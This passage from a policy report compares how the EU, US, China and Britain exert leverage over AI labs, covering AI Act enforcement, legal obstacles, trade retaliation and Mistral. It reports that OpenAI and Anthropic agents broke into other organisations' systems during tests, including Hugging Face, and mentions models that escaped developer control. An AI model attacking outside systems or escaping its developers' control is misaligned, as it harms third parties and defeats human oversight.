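The Commission can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings if there is both initial evidence that the developer has broken the Act and an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. Unlike the American order against Fable 5, this power comes from a law written for AI, so developers know in advance which rules apply.

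European officials can now demand access to developers' models, while Britain's AISI still has to ask for it. Officials also need expertise to use that access well, and the European Commission has recruited 60 outside experts to advise on risks and testing. The experts held a special meeting on 9 October 2026 about models that had escaped their developers' control.

### The first enforcement cases

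The Commission's first inquiries are about the AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic that broke into other organisations' systems in the summer of 2026. Both companies volunteered documents, but officials found them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report described in Constantin (2026), *'AI must remain under human direction'*. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said the Commission's first requests covered security, outside evaluation and how companies monitored the use of their models.

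The European Commission could open formal investigations in December 2026 or January 2027, according to Bloomberg's sources cited in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). A Commission spokesperson said only that officials were assessing the replies from OpenAI and Anthropic.

The main legal obstacle is that the AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a product goes on the market. The agents were taking part in the companies' own tests, so the companies could argue that the Act did not apply, and some lawyers agree. The Commission could reply that a developer has to assess the risks of a powerful model throughout the model's life, and that an agent attacking a real company is no longer just part of an experiment. The Commission's case would be stronger for any model that was already on sale when the test took place.

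OpenAI could also object that its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, before the Commission's enforcement powers began, although the duties had already applied for almost a year.

European enforcement also risks American retaliation. Trump has repeatedly threatened tariffs over European rules for technology companies. In December 2025 his trade representative named several European companies that could face restrictions in return, including Mistral. A large fine for an American lab could therefore hurt Mistral, the developer that Europe most wants to help.

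### Public computing and Mistral

European governments are also spending money to depend less on foreign labs. By October 2025 the EU had chosen 19 sites for "AI factories", which give researchers and companies access to public supercomputers. It also planned to raise €20 billion for up to five much larger "gigafactories", each with about 100,000 advanced chips. The €20 billion is less than OpenAI's Abilene site alone had cost by November 2026. Kalash sees the European plans as part of a wider effort by governments to avoid relying entirely on private or foreign AI.

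Mistral, founded in Paris in 2023, is the main European alternative to the American labs. It publishes the weights of many of its models, so a ministry can run them on its own computers. The French armed forces have agreed to use its technology, and France's public investment bank owns shares in the company. In September 2025 the Dutch company ASML, which makes the machines used to print advanced chips, led a funding round that valued Mistral at €11.7 billion. Anthropic raised roughly eight times that amount in November 2026.

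Mistral gives European governments a fallback for work that does not need the very best model, but they still depend on the United States because Mistral's data centres use Nvidia's chips. Mistral has also influenced the rules it has to follow. In late 2023 France, Germany and Italy tried to replace binding duties for general-purpose models with voluntary codes, partly to protect Mistral and the German developer Aleph Alpha. They won some concessions, but the duties stayed in the law.

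### Four governments compared

| Government | Main instrument | Source of leverage | Weakest point |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Purchasing and export controls | Most leading labs, cloud companies and AI chip designers are American | No law sets out when officials may block a model, so they improvise |
| China | Registration, with controls on investment, computing and travel | Labs cannot easily leave or challenge the state in court | Tighter control could drive away researchers and slow the labs |
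| Britain | Voluntary testing by AISI | Expert staff and secret knowledge that labs find useful | A lab can refuse access or withdraw it |
| European Union | The AI Act | Labs want to sell to a large, rich market | It depends on foreign models and chips, and its powers over internal testing are uncertain |
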